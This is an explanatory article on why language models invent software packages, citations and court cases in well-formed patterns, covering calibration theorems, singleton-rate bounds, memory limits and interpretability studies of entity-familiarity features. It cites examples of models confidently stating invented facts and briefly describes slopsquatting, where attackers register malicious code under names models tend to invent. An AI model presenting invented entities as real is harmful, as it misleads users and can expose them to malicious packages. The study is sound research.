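# Convention-driven confabulation: why language models invent packages, citations and court cases that fit learned patterns

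## What counts as an invented entity that fits a convention

Convention-driven confabulation occurs when a language model names a software package, scholarly paper, court case or other thing that does not exist, in the form a real name of that kind would have. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model gave a correctly formatted citation for a 2010 article that does not exist, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume, an issue and page numbers.

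### How a language model produces a name

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they use a very large body of text to adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. In post-training, they train it further, often using human ratings of its answers, to be an assistant that follows instructions and, ideally, avoids stating falsehoods.

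When someone uses the model, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A whole name therefore has a probability too. For a name made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, following a prompt c, it is the product

P(name | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

If a package name consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the whole name has a probability of 0.06. This is the probability that the text continues with that name, not that the package exists, and the calculation doesn't use a list of packages. A low probability is not evidence that a name is invented either, since a full reference has dozens of tokens and the product is tiny for many real papers too.

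A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often its answers are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a weather forecaster. At a minimum, the average forecast should match the share of days on which it rains. A stricter standard requires rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise at every other level. A forecaster who announces the long-run average every day meets both standards without any skill, so good calibration does not imply knowledge. A calibrated model can be wrong most of the time if its probabilities are low enough. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, and post-training can undo this. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and poorer calibration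 afterwards.

Users usually see only the wording, not these probabilities. "Confidence" can refer to either one, and a model can state something without hedging even though it gave it a low probability.

A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know", but models often fail to do so even when asked. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for one co-author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it gave three different wrong dates.

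### Three conditions

An output is a convention-driven confabulation if it names something that does not exist, the name follows the conventions for that kind of thing, and the output presents the thing as real. The phrase is a description rather than a settled technical term, and most research on the subject uses other words.

It is comparatively easy to check whether a package, paper or case exists, because all three have authoritative registries. PyPI and npm list Python and JavaScript packages, bibliographic indexes list papers, and law reports record cases. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, point out that bibliographic details are among the few kinds of model output that anyone can verify against such records. However, a failed search doesn't prove that something was invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study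 of references in computing education research, checked 904 references against the academic search engine Semantic Scholar and found no title match for 239. It treated these only as possible inventions, since a gap in the index, a misread title or unusual formatting could also explain the miss. A careless check can also flag a real software library as an invention, because the name a program uses to import a library can differ from the library's name in the registry.

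A convention is a pattern in how one kind of thing is named or cited. Some conventions are formal, such as the order of volume, reporter and page in an American case citation. Others are habits, such as starting Python package names with "py". Names can fit a convention more or less well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT's "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek's "Perfect Guard Group Buy" match the four initials, while Claude's "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" does not. All three answers were wrong, but a reader who knew just the acronym could have rejected only Claude's.

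The requirement that the output present the entity as real excludes fiction, placeholders and names that a user asked the model to make up. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, had GPT-4 choose a historical figure and describe that person under a new name. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose life is recognisably Robespierre's. The name is new, but the user requested it, and the person described is real.

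Hedged answers are harder to classify. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) does not count an answer as a hallucination if it openly expresses uncertainty. By the same reasoning, a reference given with a specific warning that it may not exist is not presented as real. A standing notice under the chat window that the model can make mistakes does not count as such a warning, because it appears with true answers too.

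### Hallucination and confabulation

Invented entities belong to a wider class usually called "hallucinations". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". That definition covers invented papers and packages, as well as many false statements about things that exist.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said that their own work had done so. *HalluLens*, a benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), compares the output with the model's training data and prompt instead of with the world. Its example is a model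 whose training data end in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names the Tokyo games of 2021. The answer is out of date, but under this definition it is not a hallucination. The dispute makes little difference for most invented names, because the thing named is in neither the world nor the training data.

"Confabulation" comes from medicine. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* describes confabulations as false memories that fill gaps, most often in people with severe memory impairment such as dementia, who don't intend to deceive and typically believe what they say. The closest clinical parallel is provoked confabulation, which *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes as answering a question without knowing the answer. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued for reconsidering the metaphor.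 One reason to prefer the newer word, given in *Confabulation* (2024), is that "hallucination" suggests that the model has sensory experiences. Both words come from psychiatry and invite comparison with a human mind. As applied to invented names, "confabulation" should mean only filling a gap with something plausible, without implying anything about belief.

The word also has at least three technical uses, and they conflict. The US standards agency uses it for the whole class: NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies it to any false content that a system states confidently. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices.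 Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one under identical instructions. Kim and colleagues mean almost the reverse, an answer that stays wrong under every rephrasing and setting tried. In their scheme the sotorasib error would be a "semantic illusion", because another run recovers the right answer. (Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.)

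An invented package name counts as convention-driven confabulation whether it appears in one run out of a hundred or in all of them.

### Errors that look similar

The most common related error is a wrong fact about a real thing. A false birthday for a real person is a clear example, since the person and the date both exist and only the link between them is wrong. Titles are harder to classify. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". This is a false statement about a real dissertation, but it also names a work that does not exist, which someone could copy into a bibliography. It meets the three conditions, so it belongs to both classes.

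Many faulty references point to real papers but get some details wrong. In Niimi's main experiment, GPT-4.1 produced 100 computer science references after being told to leave blank any field it was unsure of. Niimi judged whether a paper existed mainly by its title. Fifteen references were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Only those 17 count as inventions here. Some discrepancies are not errors, because, as Rao and Callison-Burch note, one paper may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, each with its own correct citation.

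Citing a real court case for something the court never said is a serious error in a legal brief, but the case exists. A search of the law reports should expose an invented case, whereas a lawyer has to read the judgment to discover that a brief misrepresents a real one.

Falsehoods copied from a source are harder to classify, because they can meet all three conditions. If a model learned of a nonexistent paper from a published bibliography, its citation looks the same as an invention, but the model repeated the name rather than composing it. Bang and colleagues would not call this a hallucination, since part of the training data supports it. "Invented" should therefore mean that the name came from neither the training text nor the prompt. Outsiders can seldom establish this for a commercial model because they cannot search its training data, so published counts of invented references probably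 include some copied ones.

To lie deliberately, a speaker must have the information that a statement is false and make it anyway for some purpose. Farquhar and colleagues set aside cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, because they see these as a similar symptom with a different mechanism. An invented reference alone does not show which mechanism produced it, so calling it a lie would require separate evidence about what the model had represented internally.

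### Producing a false name and accepting one

In the RFM example, the user named a topic and the model supplied the nonexistent paper. Some tests instead put the false name in the question. Bang and colleagues asked models about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse and an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, neither of which exists. They made the animal's name by mixing the names of real animals. A model that describes the shop's unusual collections has accepted the false name, and the researchers call the frequency of such answers the false acceptance rate. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models in a similar way.

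Published work tends to use "hallucination" both for accepting an invented name and for producing one, though they are different failures. A model that accepts a name already has a specific string to examine, while a model that produces one has nothing to examine until it starts generating the name. The right response also differs. When someone asks about Storyhouse, the model should say that it knows of no such shop, but when someone asks for papers on RFM analysis, the best answer is to list real ones. A low false acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that a model will not invent references of its own.

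The two can also occur in one exchange. A user may ask for the citation of a court case that never took place, and the model may accept the user's party names and invent a volume and page number.

### Two hard cases

Whether an entity counts as invented should depend on whether it existed when the model produced the output. If a model recommends a package that does not exist and someone registers a package under that name a week later, the recommendation was still an invention, and the registration does not turn it into a true statement about the new package. Attackers have a motive to register such names, and registering malicious code under a name that models tend to invent is known as slopsquatting.

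Lederman and Mahowald draw on a view from the philosophy of language that supports this. It holds that a name refers to a thing through a chain of causes leading back to an original naming. Here the package got its name from the model's output, so the causes run in the wrong direction. The same output a month later is harder to classify because a package now has that name. If that package has entered the model's training data or search results, the model may be referring to it. In the reverse case, the owner deleted a package after the model was trained. The model then invented nothing, but its information is out of date, as in the Olympics answer.

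Researchers disagree more about references that pair a real title with invented authors. Niimi scores these as only partly wrong because the title matches. *Testing Our Foundations* found 225 suspect references, typically ones whose title linked to a real publication but whose authors were inconsistent with it. It required repeated manual searches and verifiably fabricated details before calling any of them hallucinated. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, always applies the label when two or more fields are wrong. It would therefore count as hallucinated one of Niimi's 68 partly wrong references, which cited a real paper on a neural network called Mega with false co-authors, a false journal name and false page numbers. Depending on the rule, the share of hallucinated references in Niimi's sample could be as low as 17% or as high as 85%.

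The most useful test of whether a paper is invented is whether the details in the reference together identify one existing work. A distinctive title usually does this alone, even if the listed authors are wrong. But many works are called "An Introduction to Machine Learning", so a reference with that title, false authors and a false journal may not refer to any particular paper.

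## Why learning how names look does not teach which names exist

A language model can learn what package names or case citations look like from other names of the same kind, but it can usually learn that a particular name exists only from text that mentions it. The argument that this gap produces invented names runs as follows:

1. The form of a name is regular, so a model can learn it from examples.
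2. Which of the well-formed names exist is largely arbitrary.
3. A model that matches its training data gives some probability to well-formed names that it has never seen.
4. Some of the names it produces therefore refer to nothing.

### Objections to the premises

Few people dispute that models can learn what names look like. Kalai and colleagues use spelling as their example of a pattern that a good model learns almost without error. Some naming conventions are loose, and many real packages have names that follow no pattern, but the argument depends only on there being patterns that permit many unused names. A model has to learn the conventions well before its mistakes can pass for real names. Kalai and Vempala point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the two before it, had no great hallucination problem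 because they mostly produced gibberish.

Whether a name exists is partly arbitrary and partly predictable. Kalai and Vempala compare a made-up book title with the inequality 17 < 124,398. Perhaps nobody had written down either one before, but arithmetic settles the inequality, and no rule settles whether the book exists. Some names can still be predicted from others. A popular database probably has a Python package for connecting to it, and a journal with a volume 12 almost certainly has a volume 11. Kalai and Vempala accept a version of this for their main example, statements about who ate what for lunch and where. If many people eat the same lunch in the same place every day, a model can learn the habit and make fewer mistakes. Their proof assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the average unseen statement, and the guarantee weakens as that assumption fails.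 Partial predictability should therefore reduce the number of invented names, but only full predictability would eliminate them.

The premise about matching the training data also has apparent counterexamples. A model that always answers "I don't know" never invents a name, and neither does one that only recites its training text. Kalai and colleagues reply that both fail to approximate the distribution of the text, which is the goal of pretraining. In pretraining, the loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. New text regularly mentions packages and papers that earlier text did not, so a model that gave every unseen name zero probability would have an infinite loss as soon as one appeared. A perfect copy of the distribution behind the training text would also make no errors, but learning it would take a prohibitive amount of data.

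We can't infer from this how often a model will invent a name, because that depends on how much probability the model gives to unseen names and how many of those names exist.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that every package name in a small registry joins one of 30 subjects, such as "weather" or "invoice", to one of 20 suffixes, such as "-parser" or "-client". The convention allows 600 names, and 120 of them belong to real packages. A model has learned the convention perfectly, so it never produces a name outside the 600. It has memorised a suitable real package for 90% of requests, and for the other 10% it picks one of the 600 names at random, with equal probability.

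Of the 600 names, 480 are unused, so 80% of these draws name nothing. The share of all answers that name nothing is

0.10 × 480/600 = 0.08, or 8%.

Another 2% name a real package by luck, though it may not do what the user wanted.

More training on the convention can't lower the 8%, because the model already follows the convention without error. Better memory can: if only 5% of requests fell outside it, 4% of answers would name nothing. Partial predictability helps less. If the model had learned that only 300 of the combinations are ever plausible, and these included all 120 real ones, the share would fall to 6%. Abstention is as effective as better memory here. If the model says "I don't know" to half of the requests that fall outside its memory, 4% of all requests end in an invented name. (That is about 4.2% of the names it gives, since it now answers only 95% of requests.)

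Real conventions usually allow far more unused names. If the convention allowed 60,000 names for the same 120 packages, 99.8% of the blind draws would match no real package, and the share of invented answers would rise from 8% to almost 10%. Once unused names greatly outnumber real ones, the rate of invention depends almost entirely on how often the model guesses.

### Generating valid names and recognising them

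Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of the argument by relating generation to a yes-or-no task, the is-it-valid problem. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For the registry above, the plausible texts would be the 600 well-formed names. The training data contain only valid texts. In the is-it-valid problem, a classifier labels one text at a time as valid or invalid. Half of the test texts come from the same distribution as the training data, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

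Any language model can act as this classifier. It labels a text valid if its probability for that text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. The theorem is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The symbols mean the following:

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of is-it-valid test items that the model labels wrongly when it acts as the classifier.
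- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and add up those probabilities. Then add up the probabilities of the same texts in the training distribution. δ is the difference between the two totals.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the classifier rejects valid texts, the model has given each of them a probability at or below the threshold of 1/|E|. A calibrated model has to put about as much total probability on all texts at or below the threshold as the training distribution puts on these rejected texts. Valid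 texts can take up very little of the model's total, at most |V|/|E|, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest has to go to errors.

The bound is useful only when errors greatly outnumber valid texts. In the invented registry, |V|/|E| is 120/480, or 0.25, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have to misclassify more than 12.5% of the test items before the theorem implied any errors. The bound is more useful for scholarly citations, because there are vastly more plausible citations than real ones. It is only a lower bound, so a model that classifies well can still produce errors.

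δ should be small after pretraining because of the loss. If δ is not zero, the model could lower its loss by multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor and then rescaling so that everything adds up to one. A model that has reached a minimum of the loss, and is flexible enough to make this adjustment, has no such improvement left. This argument needs neither a particular architecture nor errors in the training data.

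The theorem holds for any language model, but applying it to names requires showing that err_iiv is large, meaning that the model can't separate real names from unused ones. If every candidate follows the convention, the classifier can't use the convention to tell them apart and has to rely on what it has memorised about particular names.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts with no pattern at all, it is possible to estimate the error rate from the training data. Suppose that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of candidates, and that a model learns from N examples. Some examples may be abstentions, which also count as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

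err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and min|E_c| is the smallest such number across all questions. For a question about someone's birthday, |E_c| is 364.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This omits the smaller terms in the paper's formula. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the full formula gives 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With one million examples, the last term grows to nearly 12 percentage points and the lower bound falls to about 8%. The 20% is also a singleton rate, which is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. If 100 examples mention 60 people's birthdays, 20 of them only once, the singleton rate is 20%, although a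 third of the birthdays are singletons.

Facts the model has seen once determine how often it errs because the singleton rate estimates how often it will meet a question that its training data never answered. This estimate uses a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. The model could remember every singleton perfectly and still err at this rate on the facts it never saw. No learning method can avoid this, because the training data contain no information about the missing answers. The theorem's proof treats those answers as if someone picked them after training had finished.

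Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version without questions or abstentions, in which each document contains at most one fact. They call the singleton rate the "monofact" estimate. In their example, if half of all posts about people's lunches appear exactly once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Their result also applies separately to each kind of fact, so a model could have a low hallucination rate for court cases and a high one for obscure packages.

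Neither bound can be much higher in general. Kalai and colleagues describe a learner that memorises every answer it has seen. For an unseen question, it abstains at the same rate as in the training data and otherwise picks uniformly at random from the candidates, much like the model in the worked example. This learner is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate. A model can therefore invent answers even when pretraining has worked as intended.

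### The difficulty with publications

The singleton theorem explains invented birthdays much better than invented papers, although false references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is "no statistical reason" for pretraining to produce false references, since real publications tend to appear in the training data more than once. Even an uncited paper is often listed on its authors' web pages and CVs and in several publication indexes. They made an exception only for very recent work. Kalai and colleagues also expect a low singleton rate for references, and write that "recurring regularities (such as grammar)" do not lead to unavoidable errors.

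Part of the conflict comes from the word "regularities". The regular part of a reference is its form (authors, year, title, journal, volume, pages). A model sees this pattern millions of times and seldom gets it wrong, as the theory predicts. But the form doesn't determine which combinations of authors and titles belong to real papers. Those combinations are irregular, so a model can get the form right and still cite a paper that doesn't exist. This reading is an inference from the theorems, but it fits their definition of errors, which places a well-formed reference to a nonexistent paper in E.

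That does not answer Kalai and Vempala's point, which is about the papers themselves. If each real paper appears several times, the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound gives no minimum error rate, but the model can still make errors. Country capitals and publications may both have low singleton rates, yet models rarely get capitals wrong, so something else has to explain the false references.

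Some publications may be rarer in training data than Kalai and Vempala supposed. Developers remove duplicates from their data, and Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. The effect of citation counts on recall also suggests this rarity. But it remains a conjecture until someone counts how often individual papers appear in a commercial model's training data.

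Both papers suggest, as an explanation, that the model stores publications badly. Kalai and colleagues observe that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data. They also have a theorem for poor models. If even the best classifier that a type of model can provide mislabels a share opt of the is-it-valid items, then err is at least 2·opt, minus the same kind of correction terms as before. They illustrate this with a trigram model that has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". The last two words before the gap are the same in both sentences, so the model can't tell them apart and gets at least half of the cases wrong. For references, however, Kalai and colleagues write only that poor representations "could be to blame", without proving it.

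### Limited memory

Several papers from 2026 examine how limited memory affects a model's recall of facts it has seen. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) separate errors on facts missing from the training data from errors on facts the model saw but stored too coarsely. If each fact has ten equally likely answers, storing one exactly takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so a 160-bit memory can hold about 48 such facts without loss. With more facts than that, some answers will be wrong even though all of them were in the training data. The researchers also taught made-up facts to Qwen3-8B by training a small add-on to the model. With the add-on's size fixed, the model made more mistakes on the facts it had seen as their number grew.

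Limited memory alone doesn't explain why a model would accept false facts, since it could forget some true ones instead. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that sees every true fact in training and has to tell them from a much larger number of false candidates. They prove that when the model gives each statement a confidence score, under the usual logarithmic loss, the most memory-efficient strategy is to give all true facts the same high score and to give that score to a fraction q of the false ones too, so no threshold can separate that fraction from the true facts. This strategy takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per true fact. Reducing q to 1% takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and each further halving takes one more.

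Because q applies to every false candidate, even a q of 1% can leave more false names than real ones with the same score. In a registry with 120 real packages and 60,000 well-formed names, about 600 false names would score the same as the 120 real ones.

Guo and Li also tested whether a model needs less memory when it is already familiar with a format. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, to recognise 10,000 real ISBNs, the 13-digit numbers that identify books. They made false ISBNs by keeping the first four digits of real ones, randomising the next eight and recalculating the final check digit, so that each number was well formed. For comparison, they trained the same model to recognise 10,000 random 13-digit numbers. All twelve runs used 14–22% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates, and the ISBN runs were no more efficient than the others.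 Pretraining made learning faster but did not measurably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

This is the most direct evidence that knowing a format does not replace memory for individual items. The result is less surprising because the researchers built the false ISBNs to match the real ones, so the format could hardly help the model tell them apart. When generating the false ISBNs, they also excluded only the 10,000 numbers on their list, so a few may identify real books. The model was therefore learning which numbers were on a list, which is a narrower task than learning which books exist.

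General patterns and individual facts may also compete for the same memory. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, divide what a model retains from training into reusable rules, arbitrary facts, and information about which examples happened to be in the training set. For a model that accepts every true arbitrary fact, and in the limit where true facts are very rare among the candidates, they prove that

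C_rule + C_gen + n·log(1/β) ≤ C.

C is the total information the model can retain from its training data, and n is the number of arbitrary facts. C_rule is the least information the model must hold about the rules, given how accurately it has learned them. C_gen is the least it must hold about which examples it saw, given the gap between its performance on training data and on new data. β is the share of false candidates it accepts. If C is fixed, a model that uses more of it for rules has less left for distinguishing true facts from false ones, so β must rise.

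Xu and colleagues tested this by training small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on artificial data resembling family trees. They kept the number of training facts constant and raised the number of rules from 16 to 256 and then 6,400. At a given model size, models trained on more rules scored more false statements as highly as true ones. The effect was smaller in larger models. A naming convention is a small rule that probably takes up little memory. In a real model, the competition for memory would come from everything else the model learns, including grammar, programming and reasoning.

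These results make limited memory a plausible reason why chatbots invent references that resemble those in their training data, but they don't establish it. The theorems prove that too little memory causes errors, but they assume random facts and idealised settings. Guo and Li's work concerns false statements that a model accepts, not ones it generates. The experiments use small models or small add-ons, and none of them measures how much memory a commercial model uses to store papers, packages or cases.

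### Experiments on singletons and miscalibration

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship that Kalai and Vempala had proved. Their first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. The training data were IMDb film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. The researchers controlled the share of records that appeared exactly once by changing how often records were repeated. They trained each model on 10,000 records, had it generate 10,000 more and counted how many of the generated records were false.

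As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. With perfect calibration, the bound would have required almost 100% false records at the highest singleton rate. The observed 50% is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate.

They then gave extra weight to some of the training records, which changed calibration but kept the singleton rate fixed. In this test, adding weight to 312 of the 5,000 training records, about 6%, halved the share of false records in some cases. The benefit disappeared when they added the same weight to every record, because that restored the original proportions.

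In their second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 artificial biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Models learned faster and invented less when the singleton rate was low. For T5-Small, with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training, and the rate of false biographies fell by roughly 40%. Its error rate on direct questions, such as a named person's birthday, stayed near its earlier level, whereas under ordinary training it continued to fall slowly.

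The timing of the repetition had opposite effects in the two model families. Repeating examples at the start of training left the T5 models' final rate of false biographies unchanged but lowered the GPT-2 models' rate by 8–10%. Repeating them at the end made the GPT-2 models worse. Most current chatbots have the same general design as GPT-2, so the 40% reduction is probably a poor guide to how well the method would work on them.

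Both sets of experiments support the predicted link between singletons, calibration and false output. They offer less support for repetition as a remedy, because a model that favours a few repeated facts will make fewer false statements when it writes freely, even if it has learned nothing more about the rest. Miao and Kearns also warn that such a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. The test also differs from the invention of names, because a record that pairs a real film with the wrong director counts as false even though everything in it exists.

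### What the theorems leave out

The lower bounds on errors depend on calibration, which post-training can change. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. They point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates by combining a fixed database of questions and answers with a calculator and having it output "I don't know" for everything else. By their theorem, a model that makes no such errors must have a large δ, so a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense. The theorems can't explain why false names persist after post-training, which Kalai and colleagues blame mainly on benchmarks that reward guessing.

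The general inequality applies to any system that produces text, including one that searches the web. But the singleton bound assumes that the training data are the only source of answers, which is no longer true when a model can look up a name in a registry. Kalai and Vempala note that even a database built entirely from the training data could help, because it would make up for the model's poor storage. Guo and Li make a similar point about memory.

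The theorems assume that the training data contain no errors and that users' questions resemble the training questions. When either assumption fails, a model may make more mistakes than the bounds imply.

The theorems also don't address confident wording. An error counts the same whether the model states it with certainty or with doubt, and in the singleton theorem the model can avoid an error only by answering correctly or abstaining completely. The theorems don't predict which false name a model will produce, either. In the worked example every unused name is equally likely, so if a model kept recommending the same nonexistent package, that would need another explanation.

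## Whether models recognise names that do not exist

A model could avoid inventing facts about a nonexistent thing by detecting that the name is unfamiliar and declining to answer, even without a list of real names. Researchers have found internal signals of unfamiliarity in several models. These signals show how familiar a name is, not whether the thing exists, and models often answer despite them.

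### Features for known and unknown names

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight Chinese model, the list has 2,048 numbers. Single numbers seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the list x as a sum:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ + b

Each d is a fixed direction (a pattern of 2,048 numbers), the a next to it measures how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with as few non-zero a's as possible. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will then correspond to one recognisable thing, such as an apology or a legal topic. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses an autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B with 32,768 directions, only 50 of which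 are active at once.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Do I Know This Entity?* to look for features that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. They asked Gemma 2, a family of open-weight Google models, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then checked which features were active on the last token of each name. They scored each known-name feature by taking the share of known names on which it was active and subtracting the share of unknown names on which it was active, and reversed the subtraction for unknown-name features. They kept the features that scored well for all four types of name.

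In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the best feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the best feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Because Ferrando and colleagues based their labels on the model's answers, a real but obscure film could count as unknown. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) separated obscurity from nonexistence by testing four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, on famous, obscure and invented names. Measures of the concentration of the model's internal activity distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.95–1.00). AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random famous name and a random invented name in the right order. The same measures separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well (0.96–1.00). An unfamiliarity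 signal is therefore weak evidence that a package or paper doesn't exist, since most real ones are obscure.

### Does the signal affect the answer?

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's internal numbers while it processes a question:

x_new = x + αd

They set α so that the addition was about twice as large as x. When they added the unknown-name direction, Gemma 2 2B refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also refused to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals and made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, where it had previously declined to answer. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the model so that it could no longer write to the unknown-name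 direction. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The features were found in the base model, before post-training, but they also changed how often the chat version refused. This suggests that post-training built refusal on an existing ability to recognise names.

The features also affected recall. Attention heads are parts of a model that move information between tokens, and some carry facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction lowered the weight even for known names, and adding the known-name direction raised it. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model both more likely to refuse and less able to retrieve anything about the name.

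Such large additions can make a model do things it wouldn't normally do. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore repeated the test with realistic values. They took a feature's value from a question about an unknown entity, copied it into a matching question about a known one, and calculated

share transferred = (abstention after copying − abstention before) / (normal difference in abstention).

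For example, suppose a model abstains on 60% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of questions about known ones. If copying the feature raises abstention on known entities from 10% to 15%, it has transferred a tenth of the normal 50-point difference.

Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect of Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name feature. But at values within the normal range, the published features transferred only a small fraction of the difference between known and unknown names. The same tests detected an effect for a separate refusal direction, used as a check, so the small result was not simply due to weak methods. Che and Li also tested a direction based on the average difference between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this direction into questions about known names had a strong effect, but removing it from questions about unknown names had little.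 In Gemma 2 2B, removal had more effect than copying. Removal may have had little effect in Llama because other parts of the model carry the same information.

The 2024 features therefore track familiarity and can force a refusal, but they explain little of the models' ordinary decisions to refuse. The models may still use familiarity in those decisions, represented in some other way.

### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

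In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, after tracing how features activated or suppressed one another as the model answered a question. When the model acted as an assistant, "can't answer" features were active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the model recognised a name, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features.

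The researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model didn't recognise the name, and the assistant replied that it could find no record of him. When the same model continued a text without the chat format, it wrote that he plays pickleball. The researchers then artificially activated the known-answer features in the chat version, and it named a seemingly random sport.

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less familiar researcher. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy's name, and strongly suppressing them eventually led the model to refuse.

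The paper in this case was real, but the same failure could also produce invented papers, because recognising an author or topic might suppress the refusal even when the model can't recall a suitable title.

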